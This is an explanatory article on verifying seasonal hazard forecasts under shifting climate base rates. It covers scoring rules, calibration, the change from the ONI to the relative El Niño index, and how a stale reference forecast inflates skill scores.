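# Verifying Probabilistic Hazard Outlooks When Base Rates Are Shifting

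## Outlooks, base rates and scores

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened. For a forecast of a single value, such as tomorrow's high temperature, this means subtracting one number from the other. Probabilities are harder to verify, because one dry day after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain does not show that the forecaster was wrong. Verifiers therefore average the scores of many forecasts and compare the result with the average score of a simple forecast, usually the event's past frequency, for the same occasions.

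Comparing a forecast with the past frequency is misleading when that frequency no longer holds. In a warming climate, a forecaster can score well just by expecting warmth, and a weak baseline can hide a real failure. Forecasters of harm from artificial intelligence have the same problem, because their record of past incidents comes from weaker systems than those now in use. Climate forecasters have dealt with it for longer, and their seasonal maps illustrate it most clearly.

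### What a seasonal outlook contains

An outlook forecasts the probabilities of broad outcomes over a coming season or longer. The Climate Prediction Center (CPC), part of the US National Weather Service, issues a new set every month. It released its winter map of 15 October 2026 during a very strong El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific that shifts weather patterns over North America. According to *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* (2026), a news release from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, the forecasters favoured a warm winter in the Pacific Northwest, the Midwest and much of the East. They thought near-normal temperatures most likely in parts of the Southeast and gave "equal chances" for much of the Southwest.

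A three-month temperature outlook gives probabilities for three categories rather than a predicted temperature. As the Climate Prediction Center's *How to Read the 3-class Three-Month Outlook maps* explains, forecasters sort 30 past seasons at each place into three groups of ten. The coldest ten define "below normal", the warmest ten "above normal" and the rest "near normal". Statisticians call these equally likely thirds terciles. The map's colours show which category is most likely, and a darker shade means a higher probability. *Understanding NOAA’s monthly and seasonal climate outlooks* warns that dark orange over Washington State does not mean a bigger departure from average than pale orange over the Great Lakes.

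The National Weather Service's *A Guide to Interpreting Climate Prediction Center Products* gives a convention for working out the other two probabilities. Where the map gives 40% for above normal, near normal stays at 33.3% and below normal gets the remaining 26.7%. To keep the unfavoured category from reaching zero, forecasters stop reducing it at 3.3% and take the rest from near normal. The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026), which accompanies the October maps, gives odds of above-normal rain exceeding 70% in parts of the extreme Southeast. At exactly 70%, the full forecast would be 70% above normal, 26.7% near normal and 3.3% below normal.

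White areas on the map mean equal chances, 33.3% for each category. (Older maps mark them "EC", a label that puzzled even meteorologists, according to FOX Weather's *NOAA's Climate Prediction Center launches new maps*.) Forecasters use white when nothing in the climate system favours any outcome, or when strong influences oppose each other. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, distinguishes these areas from regions with no forecast, because equal chances means that each outcome is as likely as it was in the past period. That is a poor forecast where most recent winters have landed in the past period's top third.

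### Climatology, base rates and drift

Climatology is the distribution of a weather or ocean quantity over a fixed past period, usually 30 years. The 30-year normal is the average over that period, though forecasters also use "normals" loosely for the whole reference set. The World Meteorological Organization's convention is to use the three most recent complete decades, currently 1991 to 2020. CPC switched to this period in May 2021. Its midpoint is the start of 2006, about 21 years before the winter of 2026–27.

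Other forecasters use different reference periods. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a machine-learning system for forecasting weeks ahead, takes its climatology from the 20 years before each forecast, so the window moves forward every year. It divides that climatology into five equal categories instead of three.

A base rate is how often an event happens in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class, and it is used as the starting probability. *CERES* (2026) describes an early-warning system for acute food insecurity. Its developers plan to compare its forecasts with the share of weeks from 2015 to 2024 in which monitored regions reached Phase 3 or worse on an international hunger scale. The reference class is all those regions over those ten years. A verifier who used only one country's weeks would get a different base rate for that country and might reach a different verdict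 on the forecasts.

CPC's forecasters face this choice each month. For the coming winter, they looked at 1991–2020 and looked closely at a handful of earlier winters with strong El Niños, including 1997–98 and 2015–16. Those winters resemble the coming one far more than the 30-year period as a whole does, but there are very few of them.

Nonstationarity is change over time in the probabilities of events. It makes the cases in a reference class steadily less like the case being forecast, which is called reference-class drift. For example, the Climate Prediction Center's August 2026 *Prognostic Discussion* compared the last 15 years with 1991–2020 and found that the U.S. warming trend for September to November was among the strongest and most widespread of any three-month period. The forecasters relied heavily on this trend in drawing the autumn map. The official climatological probability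 of above-normal autumn temperatures was still one-third, but they plainly did not believe it for most of the West.

### The scores

Start with three yes/no forecasts. A forecaster gives probabilities of 70%, 40% and 80%, and the event happens, does not happen, and happens. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 to square the gap between the probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 or 0, and verifiers average the result over all N forecasts:

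BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The three squared gaps are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.097. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who said one-third every time would have squared gaps of 0.444, 0.111 and 0.444, for a score of 0.333.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in the early 1950s and which forecasters also call ignorance, uses only p(Y), the probability given to whatever actually happened:

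IGN = −log₂ p(Y)

Here those probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, so the penalties are 0.51, 0.74 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.52. The constant forecast of one-third has a mean penalty of 1.25. The two scores agree here but differ on extreme mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. CPC's 3.3% floor would limit that penalty to about 4.9.

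Both scores are proper. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines a proper scoring rule as one that a perfect probabilistic forecast optimises in expectation. "Perfect" here means stating the true distribution from which the outcome comes. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

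q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. Forecasters who exaggerate would score better under a rule that uses the absolute gap instead of its square. If q is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 under this rule, while one who states 100% expects 0.30.

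The term q(1 − q) can make Brier scores misleading when base rates shift. It is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. If a hazard's base rate falls from 30% to 10%, a forecaster who always issues the current base rate will see the Brier score fall by more than half without becoming more skillful. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group that maintains a standard guide to these methods, also notes that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill.

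Terciles need a score that keeps track of order, because a forecast of a warm season is further off when the season is cold than when it is average. The ranked probability score does this by adding the probabilities up category by category. With Pₖ for the total forecast probability up to category k, and Oₖ equal to 0 until the category that occurred and 1 from there on,

RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

Take an outlook of 20% below, 30% near and 50% above normal, followed by an above-normal season. The running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, against 0, 0 and 1. The score is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.29. Equal chances gives running totals of one-third, two-thirds and 1, and scores 0.111 + 0.444 = 0.556. (The working group's version, which runs from 0 to 1, divides by the number of categories minus one. That turns the figures into 0.145 and 0.278 and leaves their ratio alone.)

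If the season had been near normal, the outlook would again have scored 0.29, but equal chances would have scored better, at 0.222. After a cold season, the outlook would have scored 0.89. Partial credit for near misses can change whether a forecast beats its reference. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested weather models on the start date of the Indian monsoon, in five-day bins. The models beat climatology over a larger area under the ranked score than under the Brier score, because the ranked score gives partial credit to a forecast that lands in a bin close to the right one.

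A raw score means little without something to set beside it. The general skill score supplies this:

SS = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

A_f is the forecaster's score, A_r the score of the reference forecast (the simple forecast a forecaster must beat to show skill) and A_p the score of a perfect forecast. For the Brier, ranked and discrete logarithmic scores, A_p is 0, so the formula reduces to 1 − A_f/A_r. The three yes/no forecasts have a skill of 1 − 0.097/0.333 = 0.71, and the tercile outlook 1 − 0.29/0.556 = 0.48. Real seasonal forecasts have much less skill. *Seasonal Verification Part 3*, a post on NOAA's Climate.gov, gives an average ranked probability skill of about 0.02 for CPC's temperature outlooks since 1995. It adds that a high value requires probabilities near 0 or 100%, which no one can honestly give for a season.

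Wheatcroft thinks the skill score does more harm than good. It measures improvement as a share of the gap to a perfect score, which no forecast can reach in a chaotic atmosphere. It is also biased in small samples. He considers two sets of single-value forecasts with equally large random errors, scored by mean squared error. The true skill of one over the other is zero, but the expected skill score over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.07 for thirty. He prefers the difference between the raw scores, A_f − A_r. The small-sample bias matters for seasonal work, since ten winters of forecasts take ten years to collect. A simple remedy is to print both raw scores next to the skill score.

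CPC's most visible measure is cruder. The Heidke skill score counts hits, meaning places where the category with the highest probability was the one that occurred:

HSS = 100 × (H − E) / (T − E)

H is the number of hits, T the number of forecasts and E the number of hits expected by chance, which the Climate Prediction Center's *Land Surface Monitoring and Prediction* page sets at T/3. The score is then 100 if every forecast is a hit, 0 if one-third are and −50 if none are. For May to July 2026, the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* (2026) lists a temperature score of 50.00 over the 86.64% of the map where forecasters favoured a category, which means the forecasts were correct at two-thirds of those places. Each equal-chances area counts as one-third of a hit, which lowers the score for the whole map to 43.32. For precipitation, forecasters favoured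 a category on only 41.38% of the map and scored 17.19 there, or 7.11 overall.

The Heidke score discards the probabilities. A forecaster who believes 40% and writes 90% loses nothing by it, so the score cannot detect overconfidence.

### Calibration and resolution

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 40% chance should happen about 40% of the time. Meteorologists call this reliability and check it with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability, with perfect calibration on the diagonal. *Seasonal Verification Part 3* includes a reliability diagram for CPC's temperature outlooks from 1995 to 2014. When the forecasters gave above normal a 37% chance, it happened about half the time, and they overstated the chance of below-normal seasons. The post calls this a cold bias among the forecasters. One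 would also expect this pattern if forecasters started from a one-third chance for each category when above-normal seasons were happening more than a third of the time.

*Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) compares two ways of running one AI weather model to forecast seasonal temperature. One version was overconfident, most clearly at low probabilities. The other, which was given realistic ocean conditions, was close to the diagonal on the reliability diagram.

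Resolution is the ability to sort occasions into groups that turn out differently. Someone who repeats a correct base rate forever is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution at all. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into these qualities. Group the forecasts by stated probability, with nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, an observed frequency ōₖ in each group and ō over the whole sample:

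BS = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The terms are calibration error, resolution (subtracted because more is better) and uncertainty, which depends only on the events. Mason's idealised example shows why the split is useful. Three forecasters each make ten forecasts of above-median rainfall, which occurs in five of the ten years, so uncertainty is 0.25 for all three.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill against a constant 50% |
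|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20%, on the right side in 6 years of 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 60% or 40%, on the right side in the same 6 years | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 60% or 40%, on the right side in all 10 years | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

By skill score alone, the 80/20 forecaster does worse than someone who always forecasts 50%. Mason argues that throwing those forecasts away would be a mistake, since rain did come more often after 80% than after 20%. Recalibration, the adjustment of stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, would turn the top row into the middle one without any new information. It would also help the forecaster in the bottom row, who sorted the years perfectly but gave probabilities far too close to 50%. Recalibration cannot improve the sorting, so a verifier who reports only the total score doesn't show whether a forecaster's problem is calibration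 or sorting.

### Which terms hold the base rate constant

The Brier, logarithmic and ranked probability scores use only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, not a base rate. However, the categories must be defined first, and the cut points for terciles come from the old climate normal. Verifiers introduce the assumption of constant base rates when they compare scores.

In the Brier skill score the culprit is A_r. With a historical frequency c as the reference,

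A_r = (1/N) Σ (c − oᵢ)²

The outcome has a subscript and c does not, so the same frequency applies to every occasion. In the three-forecast example, c was one-third and the skill score was 0.71, but the event happened in two of the three cases. Setting c to two-thirds lowers A_r from 0.333 to 0.222 and the skill score to 0.565, although the forecasts and outcomes are unchanged. The example shows only how much a skill score depends on c. Three cases are far too few to show that the rate had moved, and no forecaster could have used a c fitted to the outcomes afterward.

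The ranked probability skill score also assumes that the three categories are equally likely, since its cumulative reference probabilities are one-third and two-thirds. CPC's Heidke score sets E, the number of forecasts expected to be correct by chance, to one-third of the total, T. According to the page that defines the formula, this is because each category occurred 33.333% of the time during 1961–90. NOAA's *Verification Web Tool* sorts observations into categories using 1981–2010, according to its help text. If above normal now happens in half of all seasons, a forecaster who predicts above normal on every map gets a Heidke score of 25 without knowing anything about any particular season.

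The general Heidke formula does not require this choice. In the working group's invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts, 304 of 365 are correct. E is about 209, calculated from how often rain was forecast and how often it fell that year, and the score is 0.61.

Murphy's decomposition also uses a constant, the overall event frequency ō. Suppose an event happens 20% of the time in the first half of a record and 60% in the second, and a forecaster gives exactly those probabilities in each half. Then ō is 40%, and the forecaster gets a resolution of 0.04 for knowing which half of the record it is. The working group warns that pooling unlike samples like this can overstate skill.

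### The order of the work

A verifier has to settle some of these matters before others, because each step uses the result of the one before it.

1. Define the event: the place, the period, the threshold and the data source that will settle the outcome. A base rate belongs to an event, so nothing else can start until this is fixed.
2. Choose the reference forecast, and do it before seeing any scores. With a trend in the record, the 30-year climatology may be too easy to beat.
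3. Estimate the base rate that holds now. This means picking a reference class, checking it for drift and, where the event depends on how much there is to damage, dividing counts by exposure, the amount of activity or property that could suffer it.
4. Test without hindsight. Seasonal records are short, so verifiers lean on hindcasts, forecasts made now for past dates with the current method, and it is easy to let the answers leak into them.
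5. Recalibrate, using cases that played no part in the test.
6. Treat rare events separately. A record with two or three occurrences cannot support a reliability diagram, and it may not be able to show whether the rate has changed at all.

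## Defining the event when "normal" moves

Suppose a town's July temperatures averaged 24°C from 1991 to 2020, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 1°C. A forecaster giving the probability of a hot July there has to define "hot". The simplest definition is a fixed threshold, such as 25°C. "Hot" can also mean among the warmest third of Julys in a past period, such as 1991–2020, or among the warmest third of the Julys that today's climate would produce.

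If the climate holds still, the choice affects only how often a hot July happens. If the average rises, the fixed and past-period thresholds stay where they are while temperatures move up past them. In a normal distribution the top third begins 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, at 24.43°C in this town. When the mean rises by δ standard deviations and the spread stays the same, the chance of passing the old line is

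P(above normal) = Φ(δ − 0.43)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A rise of half a standard deviation gives Φ(0.07), or 53%. A full standard deviation gives Φ(0.57), or 72%.

| Average July now | Chance of passing 25°C | Chance of passing the top-third line for 1991–2020 | Chance of passing the top-third line for the current climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0°C | 16% | 33% | 33% |
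| 24.5°C | 31% | 53% | 33% |
| 25.0°C | 50% | 72% | 33% |

The chance of a below-normal July drops from 33% to 18% and then to 8%, while the official probability of each category stays at one-third.

In its ocean briefings, the Climate Prediction Center counts a marine heatwave when daily sea temperatures stay above the 90th percentile of 1991–2020 for at least 14 days. For a single normally distributed quantity, the chance of exceeding the 90th percentile rises from 10% to 22% when the mean rises by half a standard deviation, and to 39% when it rises by a full one. The same shift changes the probability of rarer events by a larger factor.

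Fixed thresholds suit people whose losses depend on the temperature itself. Blossom freezes at much the same temperature whatever the past 30 years were like, and a transformer's rating does not rise with the climate. The event also means the same thing in every decade, so nobody has to reclassify old seasons. The drawback is that the base rate keeps changing. A fixed reference period works the same way. Dixon (2026) reports in *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* that the world in November 2026 was about 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. That comparison shows the total warming, which a comparison with a moving normal would not.

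Thresholds defined relative to a past period are useful to people who have adapted to local conditions, such as farmers who chose their crops for the climate of recent decades. They also let forecasters show places with different climates, such as Phoenix and Seattle, on one map. As the period ages, the thresholds gradually become less representative of current conditions, and they change abruptly when forecasters replace the period.

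A threshold relative to current conditions helps people who want to know what is unusual about the coming season apart from the trend, but it can mislead people exposed to heat. Once the town's average reaches 25°C, a July of 25.2°C counts as near normal, although only about one July in nine was that warm in the old climate. Forecasters and verifiers also have to agree on how to estimate the current climate, because a different estimate can change whether the event counts as having occurred.

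### The two El Niño indices

In February 2026 CPC moved its definition of El Niño from the past-period kind to the current-conditions kind. The old measure was the Oceanic Niño Index (ONI), which covers a box of the Pacific called Niño-3.4, within 5° of the equator and between 120°W and 170°W:

ONI = three-month average of (T − C)

T is the month's sea surface temperature in the box and C is the 30-year average for the same calendar month. An index value of +0.5°C marks El Niño and −0.5°C marks La Niña, its cold counterpart. An episode enters the historical list when the index stays past the threshold for five consecutive overlapping three-month seasons.

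C lags behind a warming ocean. The World Meteorological Organization's briefing note *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026) estimates that the tropical oceans are warming by about 0.11°C per decade. Over 30 years that comes to roughly 0.3°C, more than half of the 0.5°C that separates El Niño from neutral. This makes El Niño easier to declare and La Niña harder, and without adjustment, forecasters could eventually declare El Niño almost permanently.

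Van Oldenborgh, Hendon and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Defining El Niño indices in a warming climate* (2021): subtract the temperature departure of the whole tropical ocean. The formula for the Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI) comes from L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues, in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events* (2024):

RONI = (ONI − TropAve) × σ(ONI) / σ(ONI − TropAve)

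TropAve is the three-month average departure for all oceans between 20°S and 20°N, and σ is the standard deviation over the years. Suppose the Niño box is 1.2°C above its 30-year average, the tropics are 0.4°C above theirs, and the scaling factor is 1.2. The RONI is then 1.2 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 0.96. If every tropical ocean warms by another 0.3°C, the ONI rises to 1.5 but the RONI stays at 0.96.

The Niño box and the rest of the tropics tend to warm and cool together, so subtracting one from the other leaves a series that varies less, and the ±0.5°C threshold would catch fewer events. The scaling factor, a ratio of standard deviations, restores the old amplitude so that forecasters can keep the threshold. L'Heureux and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for each season because the ONI varies much more in some seasons than in others. They recommend updating it whenever the 30-year climatology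 changes, so the new definition still depends on a past period.

Measuring the contrast makes physical sense because tropical rain forms where the sea is warm compared with the tropical average. That average largely sets the upper-air temperature, which varies little from place to place near the equator. L'Heureux and colleagues found that the relative index accounts for about 5–10% more of the variation in winter rainfall over parts of the southern United States and eastern Australia, a modest gain. According to NOAA's *Prolonged period of above-average temperatures in the equatorial Pacific*, the agency's forecasters watched both indices from 2021 before they switched.

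### How the record changed

The 2015–16 El Niño was the strongest on record by the ONI. But the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*, a table of RONI values since 1950, lists its peak as 2.4°C, equal to that of 1997–98 and just below the 2.5°C of 1982–83.

The following winter's La Niña had the opposite problem. The ONI barely passed −0.5°C, whereas the RONI reached −1.1°C. NOAA declared a La Niña in real time, but Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, whose threshold is −0.8°C, at first did not. By June 2017, drought and food shortages had affected 26.5 million people in the Horn of Africa. WMO argues that a clearer signal could have supported earlier action. That is plausible but hard to test, and WMO also says that Indian Ocean conditions contributed to the drought.

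The peak of the 2023–24 El Niño falls from +2.1°C to +1.5°C, and the event drops from the top five to tenth place. The lower value better fits the event's effects across the northern midlatitudes, which Bob Henson reports in *A new and better way to keep tabs on El Niño* were generally weaker than forecasters had expected.

Weak events can change category, but strong ones change at most in rank. The Climate Prediction Center's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)*, a circular for users, lists 1958–59, 2014–15 and 2019–20 as winters that no longer count as El Niño, and 1992–93 as one that now does. It also removes two La Niña winters from the 1970s and adds 2024–25. When the circular was written, 2025–26 was likely to be added too.

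Forecasters treated the winter of 2019–20 as neutral at the time. In January 2026, CPC routinely updated the ONI's base period to 1996–2025, and Gujarat Weather's *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026) showed that the update had turned the winter into a weak El Niño. The new normal for the Niño box was slightly cooler than the old one, so the same water temperatures now gave higher anomalies. A month later, the winter became neutral again under the RONI.

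Even the relative index depends on the data behind it. On 10 August 2026 CPC moved the RONI to a new version of its sea temperature dataset, ERSSTv6, because NOAA's data centre was discontinuing version 5. *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities* (2026), by the consulting meteorologist Jan Null, uses the new version and again lists 1958–59 and 2014–15 as El Niño winters, because one three-month value in each rose from 0.4°C to exactly 0.5°C. Those winters qualify only if 0.5°C counts. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026), which announced the new index, requires a historical episode to be greater than 0.5°C, while CPC's 30 November slides, *ENSO* (2026), say greater than or equal to 0.5°C.

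### What the change cost

The relative index is harder to forecast for part of the year. L'Heureux and colleagues correlated forecast departures with observed ones in hindcasts from seven climate models, starting in 1991. Correlations were about 0.1 to 0.3 lower for the relative index for target months in roughly the first half of the year, and about equal in the second half. The differences were statistically significant only for some models and lead times, mostly for March to May.

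The cause is what the formula subtracts. In spring the models predict the average temperature of the tropics fairly well, and that average moves with the Niño box, so removing it removes something predictable. The long warming trend does not explain all of the loss, because taking a straight-line trend out of the predicted Niño-3.4 values slightly improved their skill. Whatever the mix of causes, a verifier who compared CPC's spring forecasts from before and after February 2026 could find a decline when the forecasters had become no worse at their job. (The Climate Prediction Center also reports slightly lower errors for the RONI in recent multi-model forecasts. Error and correlation measure different things, so both findings can hold.)

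The RONI leaves out background warming, but someone forecasting a season's temperature has to include it as well as El Niño, as L'Heureux and colleagues point out. Researchers using older studies have to check which index a label such as "moderate" is based on.

A relative threshold does not guarantee a steady base rate either. The eastern tropical Pacific has cooled over recent decades while most other oceans have warmed, so the contrast between them has shifted towards La Niña. Null counts 26 La Niña winters among the 77 from 1949–50 to 2025–26, including seven of the last ten. L'Heureux and colleagues warn that forecasters will need to re-evaluate the index if the Niño region and the tropical average diverge significantly.

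### Hurricane seasons

NOAA's Atlantic hurricane outlooks give probabilities for an above-normal, near-normal or below-normal season. It classifies seasons by accumulated cyclone energy, which adds up the squared wind speeds of the season's storms at six-hour intervals. In the 2020 outlook, "above normal" meant more than 120% of the 1981–2010 median, or about 111 units. From 2021 it meant more than about 130% of the 1951–2020 median, or about 126 units. A season of 120 units would be above normal under the 2020 definition but near normal under the 2021 one.

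The 70-year period includes the quiet 1970s and 1980s as well as the busy decades since 1995, which makes the threshold less sensitive to the start date but a weaker guide to how often busy seasons happen now. NOAA also publishes a 30-year average count of named storms. That average rose from 12 to 14 in 2021, so a 13-storm season, once above average, is now below it.

### Scoring an archive of old forecasts

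When forecasters update a normal period, their archived probabilities stay the same but the category boundaries change. Suppose the town's July average is now 24.75°C. Under the old normal of 24°C, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives above normal a 63% chance. The weather service then adopts a newer period with an average of 24.25°C, and a verifier re-sorts all the past Julys by the new terciles. Only 53% of Julys now count as above normal, so the forecaster appears overconfident by ten percentage points.

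The mismatch adds about 0.01 to the expected Brier score and lowers the skill score, measured against a constant forecast of one-third, by about 0.03. CPC's average ranked skill for temperature is only about 0.02. Although the ranked score differs from the Brier score, an error of this size could obscure the skill a verifier is trying to measure.

Verifiers should therefore score each forecast by the definition in force when it was issued. The probability applied to that definition, and the forecaster could not have known how a committee would later change it. This is practical for El Niño because CPC still updates the old index files, so a verifier can score a January 2026 outlook with the ONI. A summary that spans the switch should report forecasts issued under each definition separately, because the two events have different base rates.

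A verifier who wants a single event definition throughout can rerun the current method as hindcasts, or convert old forecasts if the archive holds their full probability distributions. Either is a legitimate test of the method, but neither replaces the score of the forecasts that people received.

Along with the probability, forecasters need to record the index, the base period, the dataset and its version, the threshold, whether a value exactly on the threshold counts, and the date on which the verifier will read the result. (A forecast of AI incidents needs the equivalent details.) The reading date matters because CPC's RONI values can change for up to two months after it first posts them. The dataset matters because indices from different sea temperature products can differ by more than 0.3°C.

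WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), published on 3 December, calls the present El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950. The Climate Prediction Center (CPC) has been giving probabilities for a narrower event, a three-month RONI of +2.5°C or more. Its *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 8 October gave that event an 83% chance for October to December, and on 12 November CPC lowered the figure to about 60%. The latest RONI value, for August to October, was +2.0°C.

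The two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.03 and 0.16 if the index reaches 2.5°C, and 0.69 and 0.36 if it stops at 2.4°C. A verifier who took the WMO's announcement as the outcome would count the October forecast as a success, which CPC's own index has not yet confirmed.

Whether 2.5°C would be a record depends on the dataset. In version 5, the El Niño of 1982–83 reached 2.5°C, so the new event would only tie it. In version 6, which CPC was using when it issued both forecasts, the 1982–83 peak is 2.4°C.

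## Choosing the reference forecast

Once forecasters have defined the event, the verifier chooses a simple reference forecast for them to beat. In a stable climate, the event's past frequency is a good choice because it is easy to look up and nobody can improve on it without knowing something about the season ahead. In a changing climate, a forecaster can beat it by knowing only that the climate has changed, and the skill score alone won't show whether they can also tell a warm winter from a cold one.

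### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary planet that is all ocean apart from two small islands. Its weather is unpredictable, so the best anyone can do is know each island's long-run distribution of temperatures. Hamill and Juras drew daily maximum temperatures from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on island 1 and −α on island 2. Each day's forecast was 100 more independent random draws from the same island's distribution. The event was a temperature above zero, and they simulated 40,000 days on each island for every value of α.

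Forecasters who know nothing about tomorrow should have no skill. Their Brier skill score is zero at α = 0, but it rises as α grows. Two other common measures also rise, the equitable threat score and a score based on the relative operating characteristic, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate.

The cause is the reference. Over both islands together the event happens half the time, so the usual calculation gives a reference probability of 50% on each of them. Suppose the forecasters state the exact long-run probability, p on the warm island and 1 − p on the cold one. Their expected Brier score is p(1 − p), the reference's is 0.25, and the skill score is

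SS = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

At α = 0.5, p is 69% and the skill score is 0.15. They rise to 84% and 0.47 at α = 1, and to 98% and 0.91 at α = 2. All of this skill comes from knowing which island the forecast is for.

Pooling also inflates the scores of forecasters who have real skill. When the islands differ enough, everyone scores close to perfect, and a verifier can hardly tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

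Hamill and Juras found the same effect in 25 winters of US rain forecasts, from 1979 to 2003. They scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day using the equitable threat score. This score counts hits as a share of all the occasions when the event was forecast or observed, after removing the hits expected by chance. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. When they sorted places into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results, they got about 0.28.

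Hamill and Juras extend their warning to samples that mix seasons or times of day, and the same arithmetic applies to samples that mix decades. Suppose that in the town from the previous section, above-normal Julys happened 33% of the time in the first half of a record and 72% in the second, after the town's July average had risen by one standard deviation. A forecaster who states 33% every year in the first half and 72% every year in the second knows nothing about any particular July beyond its base rate. That forecaster's skill is 0.15 against the pooled frequency of 52%. It is 0.26 against a frozen reference of one-third, which is about right in the first half but far too low in the second.

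### Scoring each climate separately

The remedy Hamill and Juras prefer is to split the sample into groups with similar base rates and analyse each one separately. If a verifier needs a single number, they offer two ways to get it. Let group k contain nₖ of the N forecasts and have its own base rate, and let A_f(k) and A_r(k) be the Brier scores of the forecaster and of that base rate within the group. The verifier can average the reference scores first and calculate the skill once:

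SS = 1 − A_f / Σ (nₖ/N) A_r(k)

Or the verifier can calculate the skill in each group and average that:

SS = Σ (nₖ/N) [1 − A_f(k)/A_r(k)]

On the two islands both methods give zero, apart from sampling error. They differ when the event is much more common in one group than in another, as Hamill and Juras showed in a second experiment. The event was now a temperature above 2. Forecasts on island 1 were still useless, but those on island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes. When temperatures varied equally on both islands, the event happened on 2% to 3% of days on each, and the pooled threat score was 0.19, about halfway between the islands' own scores of roughly 0 and 0.42. When they tripled the spread of temperatures on island 2, the event happened there on 26% of days, the island's own score rose to 0.53, and the pooled score rose to 0.50. More than 98% of the hits came from island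 2.

Hot extremes in a warming record are lopsided in the same way. Most come from recent decades, so a verifier who pools them mostly scores those decades. The second formula corrects this, but the first still gives more weight to the group with more uncertain outcomes.

Outliers can distort the second formula's result when events are rare. Forecasting the base rate then has a very low error, so a few modest misses can produce a large negative skill score, which goes into the average. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that a weighted average may not resist outliers when the groups are small. A decade of seasonal forecasts for winter is a very small group because it covers only ten winters.

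Hamill and Juras also suggest changing the event, so that forecasters predict whether the temperature will exceed a percentile of each place's own distribution. The base rate is then the same everywhere. Applied to periods instead of places, this means defining the event relative to the current climate, which has the drawbacks described earlier. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that the new event may no longer address the researcher's question.

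All these remedies need a base rate for each group. Hamill and Juras would ideally take it from a long series of independent data. That is sensible when the groups are islands, but when they are periods, a long series is the most likely to be out of date. A short series also causes problems. In *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues (2025) scored the winter forecasts that three European centres had issued since the early 2000s. They had to measure departures from an eight-year climatology, and their results were clearly sensitive to that choice.

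Taking the base rate from the outcomes being verified gives the reference forecast information the forecaster did not have, which makes the forecaster look less skilled than they are. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) avoids this by building its climatology from data outside the sample, according to its *Verification methodology*. It also uses a nine-day window of dates so that the reference does not jump between one forecast start and the next. The next section covers how to estimate a current base rate from a short, shifting record.

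### How much skill a shift creates

By the formula in the first section, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) for a forecaster who knows the current base rate q, and (c − q)² + q(1 − q) for a stale reference c. The skill score is therefore

SS = (q − c)² / [(q − c)² + q(1 − q)]

For above-normal Julys in the town, c is one-third. If the average has risen by half a standard deviation, q is 52.8%, and the skill score is 0.038/0.287, or 0.13. After a full standard deviation q is 71.5%, and the score is 0.146/0.350, or 0.42. The same shift produces skill on the other measures too:

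| Measure | Shift of half a standard deviation | Shift of a full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier skill for "above normal", against one-third | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Ranked probability skill for all three categories, against equal chances | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Heidke score for always forecasting "above normal" | 29 | 57 |
| Squared-error skill for forecasting the current average, against the old average | 0.20 | 0.50 |

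Every score in the table is for a forecaster who gives the same forecast every year, yet the scores are large by the standards of the field. With a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation, this forecaster matches the average ranked probability skill of CPC's temperature outlooks, about 0.02.

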